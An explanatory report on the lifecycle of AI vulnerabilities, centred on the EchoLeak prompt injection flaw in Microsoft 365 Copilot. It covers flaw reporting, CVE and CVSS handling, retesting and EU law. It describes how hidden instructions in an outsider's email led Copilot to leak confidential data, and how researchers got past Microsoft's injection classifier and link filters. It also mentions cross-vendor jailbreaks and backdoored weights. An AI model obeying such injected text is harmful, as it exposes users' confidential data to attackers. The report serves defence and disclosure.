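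| May | Microsoft completes the repair on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Labs publish the flaw |

Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Customers could hardly check for attacks themselves, because a successful theft would have given the user no obvious sign.

EchoLeak was an AI vulnerability, meaning a weakness in a model, its data or the system around it that someone can exploit to cause harm. Lifecycle management means finding, recording, repairing and rechecking such weaknesses from a component's design until its retirement. Microsoft and Aim Labs managed this one well by the standards of ordinary software, because Microsoft repaired it before it became public. But Microsoft closed only the route Aim Labs had found, and the underlying weakness remains in current language models.

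### Instructions hidden in data

When a worker asks Copilot a question, its software searches for relevant emails and documents and places them in the model's prompt, along with the question and Microsoft's own instructions. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows text as an instruction when it should only process it as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate may get an interview by hiding a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

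In EchoLeak, the hidden instructions were in the attacker's email. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, the model could put confidential details from other documents into a part of its answer that the worker's software then sent out automatically. Aim Labs got past the classifier Microsoft had installed to catch injected instructions, its filter for links in answers, and its rule limiting which websites an answer could contact.

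The worker was allowed to read everything Copilot retrieved, so Copilot's access permissions did not stop the attack. The leak was possible because the same prompt contained both a stranger's text and the company's secrets.

### Threat modelling and discovery

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. For an ordinary mail program, engineers worry about attachments, links and badly formed messages, but not about what the text means, because the program only displays it. An assistant built on a language model may act on anything it reads, so its threat model has to cover everyone who can write to its sources, including outside senders and people who write shared documents and web pages. The EchoLeak attacker, for example, had no account and could not ask Copilot questions.

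Willison (2025) offers a quick test for such designs, the "lethal trifecta". Data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send information out. Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products, so a threat model written before EchoLeak could have included this attack.

Researchers also discover vulnerabilities in AI models differently. A researcher who makes ordinary software crash can usually trace the crash to particular lines of code, and a scanner can then search for the same mistake elsewhere. Part of EchoLeak was like this, because the link filter was ordinary code that failed to recognise one kind of link. The model's response to the email could not be traced to particular lines of code. Researchers look for this kind of weakness by trying different wordings, and there are so many possible wordings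 that a failed search is little evidence of safety.

### Reporting a flaw in eight services

Aim Labs could send its report to Microsoft's Security Response Center, but people who find flaws in other vendors' AI products may have nowhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

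Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors to improve matters. It has three main parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, for flaws in a model's outputs, states how often the bad output appears.
- Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and would pay rewards for flaws beyond security. At present, terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" can put researchers off.
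- A coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected, and set a delay before publication.

The third part matters because the same flaw often appears in several models. If one company repairs the flaw and publishes the details, attackers can try to exploit it in the other models.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated the repair of ordinary software flaws, has handled such a case. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways of getting round chatbots' safety rules. One worked on eight services and the other on seven, with almost identical wording on each. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

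A coordinator can warn all the companies at once, but they may still disagree about whether there is anything to repair. The only company statement in the notice is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in its architecture. The notice marks DeepSeek "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but lists it among the affected services in the main text. CERT/CC reports that various companies have changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but does not identify them.

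*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows up on the 2025 proposal. It compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers then built a form that has six required fields and can send one machine-readable report to many developers, agencies and databases. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Nor have they addressed flaws that spread when companies fine-tune a shared model, which they leave to future work.

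Several organizations may share responsibility for those flaws. Suppose a law firm uses an assistant that a software company built on another developer's model, and the model follows instructions hidden in contracts. The developer can retrain the model, which may take months. The software company can restrict what the assistant can do, perhaps within days, and the law firm can switch it off immediately. All three need the vulnerability report, and a component inventory can show which other products use the same model. With EchoLeak, Microsoft controlled the whole assistant and could repair it without waiting for a new model.

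Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC will check whether weaknesses in reports from FLARE-AI also affect other products. However, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to act has had to use CISA's new platform instead of CERT/CC since 17 November 2026.

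### What counts as one vulnerability

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the international catalogue of software flaws. Each entry has a number, so researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. In ordinary software, an entry usually corresponds to a single mistake that one repair can remove.

Microsoft created one entry for EchoLeak, covering the data leak in one product, although Aim Labs had to defeat several protections to cause it. This seems the most useful choice, because an entry is only worth tracking if someone can repair the flaw it refers to. An entry for the root cause, that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, would apply to all of them, and nobody could ever close it. Creating an entry for each wording of the attack would produce an unlimited number of entries.

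The people who run the catalogue have found the question difficult. When its AI working group asked members when they would assign a number, the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to January minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October, the group had drafted a guide for companies releasing AI products. The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

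The catalogue also sorts flaws by type, and EchoLeak's type has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, lists it as command injection (CWE-77). Microsoft's current entry uses a broader injection category, CWE-74. Prompt injection has its own category, CWE-1427, which CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows applied to a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. A security team that searched only for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak.

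The GitLab record is also more useful to customers because it lists the affected versions, such as those from 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4. Companies that run their own copy can use this list to check whether they need to update. The EchoLeak record has a dash where the version should be, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers. Both flaws involve prompt injection, so the missing version number is due to cloud hosting, not machine learning.

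### Two severity scores for one leak

Security teams often decide what to repair first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). They used the same formula but disagreed on two questions.

| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
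| How much confidential data could leak? | High | High |
| Could an attacker alter data? | To a low degree | No |
| Does the harm cross a security boundary? | Yes | No |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Version 3.1 of the system adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for its impact. Both assessors chose the easiest option for every question about the attack, which gives

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

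A high loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56. The NVD counts no other loss, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60, and the total of 7.49 rounds up to 7.5. In Microsoft's assessment, the low loss of integrity adds to the impact, and the boundary crossing changes the impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08.

If the NVD had changed only its answer about the boundary, its score would have risen to 8.6. That answer depends on what an assessor counts as the boundary. An outsider's email led to the release of a company's files, which suggests that the harm crossed a boundary. But the model, the email and the files were all within the same Copilot session. Engineers can point to the code that separates zones in an ordinary program, but a prompt has no such separation within it.

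Both assessors also judged that the attack needed no user action. The worker did have to ask Copilot something eventually, but only as part of normal work. Counting that question as user interaction would have lowered the scores to 8.2 and 6.5. CVSS 4.0 has an intermediate category for such passive involvement.

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works, which matters for a model that may respond differently each time. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common security risks, is developing a separate scoring system for AI that accounts for features such as an agent's autonomy. CISA records a few judgements that lead to a decision, rather than a single number. For EchoLeak, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that criminals could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was total.

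Automated forecasts can also mislead. One system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of other flaws, even though Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak for every customer 18 months earlier.

### Why the repair may never be complete

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by the customer's name. If the program pastes the name into a database command, an attacker can type a command as part of the name. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains.

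A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to prioritize their own instructions, but these methods only make the model less likely to follow instructions that appear in the data. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

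Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. EchoLeak supports this, since Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier by making the email look like an ordinary business message.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable deputies". A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In ordinary software, engineers can usually correct the mistake that allows this, but with a language model they have to assume that it will sometimes happen and limit the damage. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

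The argument concerns current models and is not a mathematical proof, so a different design might one day keep instructions and data apart. But it gives buyers reason to be wary of any claim that a product stops prompt injection, and it supports using runtime guards written in ordinary code.

Under a simple design rule that David C takes from an online discussion, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger cannot open a company's files, so an assistant should not be able to open them while reading a stranger's email. The next table applies this rule and two alternatives to an office assistant. Each removes one part of Willison's trifecta.

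| What engineers remove | Rule | What users lose | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from attackers | Never retrieve email from outside the company | Answers about customers and suppliers | Use a colleague's stolen account |
| Private data | Block access to other files once an outside email is in the prompt | Comparing a supplier's email with the contract | Distort the summary of the email |
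| A way out | Allow no links, images or outgoing messages in answers | Convenient links to sources | Show the user a false answer |

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications and now removes certain links and images from incoming content. These measures make data theft harder, but stopping data from leaving would not prevent an injected instruction from making an answer wrong, for example by replacing a supplier's bank details with the attacker's.

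Later that year, a flaw with a similar description appeared in Copilot for Microsoft Word. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same score of 9.3 and the same answers to the scoring questions. The public description is too brief to show whether the two flaws had the same cause.

### Reproducing and retesting a failure that comes and goes

With ordinary software, an engineer can usually reproduce a reported failure by following the steps in the report, then repeat them after the repair to confirm that the failure has gone. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so neither check is conclusive. If a prompt injection works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work and may wrongly close the report.

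The table shows how many attempts an engineer needs at different success rates, and how well an attacker would do by sending 1,000 emails. It assumes that the attempts are independent.

| How often the attack works | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that at least one of 1,000 emails works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
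| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10% |

If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.1%, an attacker who can send 1,000 emails will still probably succeed. For this reason, the standard report proposed in 2025 includes the frequency of a failure, and a vendor should state the rate before and after a repair. Even a very low rate applies only to the wordings that the vendor tested.

To reproduce a failure, engineers also need to know the exact conditions, including the model version, the settings and the documents the assistant retrieved. A hosted model may have changed since the incident. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, announced a reporting scheme for AI agents in August 2026. Members have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the permissions it had, and they have to report near misses.

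Retraining a model can reopen an old weakness. A repair in ordinary code stays in place until somebody changes that code. But when a developer trains a model to ignore a certain kind of injected instruction, the repair consists of small changes to many weights. Later training for another purpose can alter those weights, and a new model trained from scratch does not include the repair. Filters around the model can also become less effective, because engineers may have tuned them to how the old model behaved.

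A practical way to check whether old attacks work again is to keep every attack that has been fixed and rerun it after each update. With 40 stored attacks, making 300 attempts at each would take 12,000 runs and give a 95% chance of noticing any particular attack that worked again in 1% of attempts. A manufacturer with an approved plan for model changes, like the one for the sepsis alarm, could include these runs in its protocol.

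### Telling users, and retiring a model

Vendors of ordinary software have to tell users about a flaw because users must install the fix. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw without any action from its customers, who learned of it about a month later. By then, customers could no longer test whether their data had been at risk and had to rely on Microsoft's records. A useful notice about a flaw in a hosted assistant would therefore state when the flaw existed, which data it could have exposed and how the vendor looked for attacks.

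By contrast, when people download a model's weights, the developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies already in use, and may not know who has them.

Retirement also depends on whether a model is hosted or downloaded. When a supplier switches off a hosted model, customers have to retest their systems with its replacement. A downloaded model can remain in use indefinitely, and models that other companies fine-tuned from it may keep its weaknesses. Retiring either kind of model leaves behind stored prompts, training data and search indexes that may hold confidential text, so the owner has to delete those separately.

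### Duties under European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most take effect in December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers have to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities through a single online platform, which Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirms is in operation. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

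| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Suppose the maker of a home robot learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using prompt injection to access the robot's camera. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the maker releases a repair on 10 March, the final report is due by 24 March. The final report's deadline is based on the assumption that a repair settles the matter, but a new filter may block only the wordings the criminals have used so far.

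EchoLeak would probably not have triggered the duty to report an exploited vulnerability. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Aim Labs was doing research, and Microsoft knew of no attacks. A cloud service sold on its own may also fall outside the Act, which covers products and the remote processing they depend on.

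Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article does not name prompt injection, but instructions hidden in a CV would seem to count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

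The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Developers should check which date now applies to their system.

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of TS 104 223, the technical specification on which David C based the NCSC's advice. Its requirements cover secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it, and does not prove that an assistant can resist prompt injection.

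### Does AI need a scheme of its own?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping the existing system, because a CVE number should identify a specific flaw that someone can repair. An entry recording that a model can be misled would apply to every model and give security teams nothing to do. In NVIDIA's view, the flaw usually lies in the application that gives the model too much access or fails to check its output. NVIDIA has an interest in this position because it makes models and the software that runs them. But EchoLeak fits the position well, since Microsoft could name a product in the record and repair it.

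Adding large numbers of model flaws could also overload the catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that 50,000 to 70,000 new entries were expected in 2026. Some supposedly new difficulties were already known. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later recognised many of them in AI systems.

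The argument for a separate scheme is that AI can cause harm without an attacker. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes reporting any "flaw", meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, because many reports of bias do not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability. Similarly, the first Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly in Michigan without any breach of security. A CVE entry would have been the wrong place to record those results, but hundreds of other hospitals needed to know about them.

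The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a shared reporting form does not require a single catalogue. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and sends each report to the organisations that handle that kind. Repairable security weaknesses can then go through the existing CVE process, with a success rate and a model version added. Regulators and incident databases can deal with the rest. This arrangement builds on the experience of CERT/CC and software vendors, and it would let a hospital report a dangerous model even if no one had attacked it.

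Existing practice needs to change most for shared models. Even NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve its own CVE entry, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using. An entry could include the file's hash, and companies could search their inventories for it. Fine-tuned or compressed versions may still contain the backdoor, but the search would find them only if their makers had recorded which model they started from.
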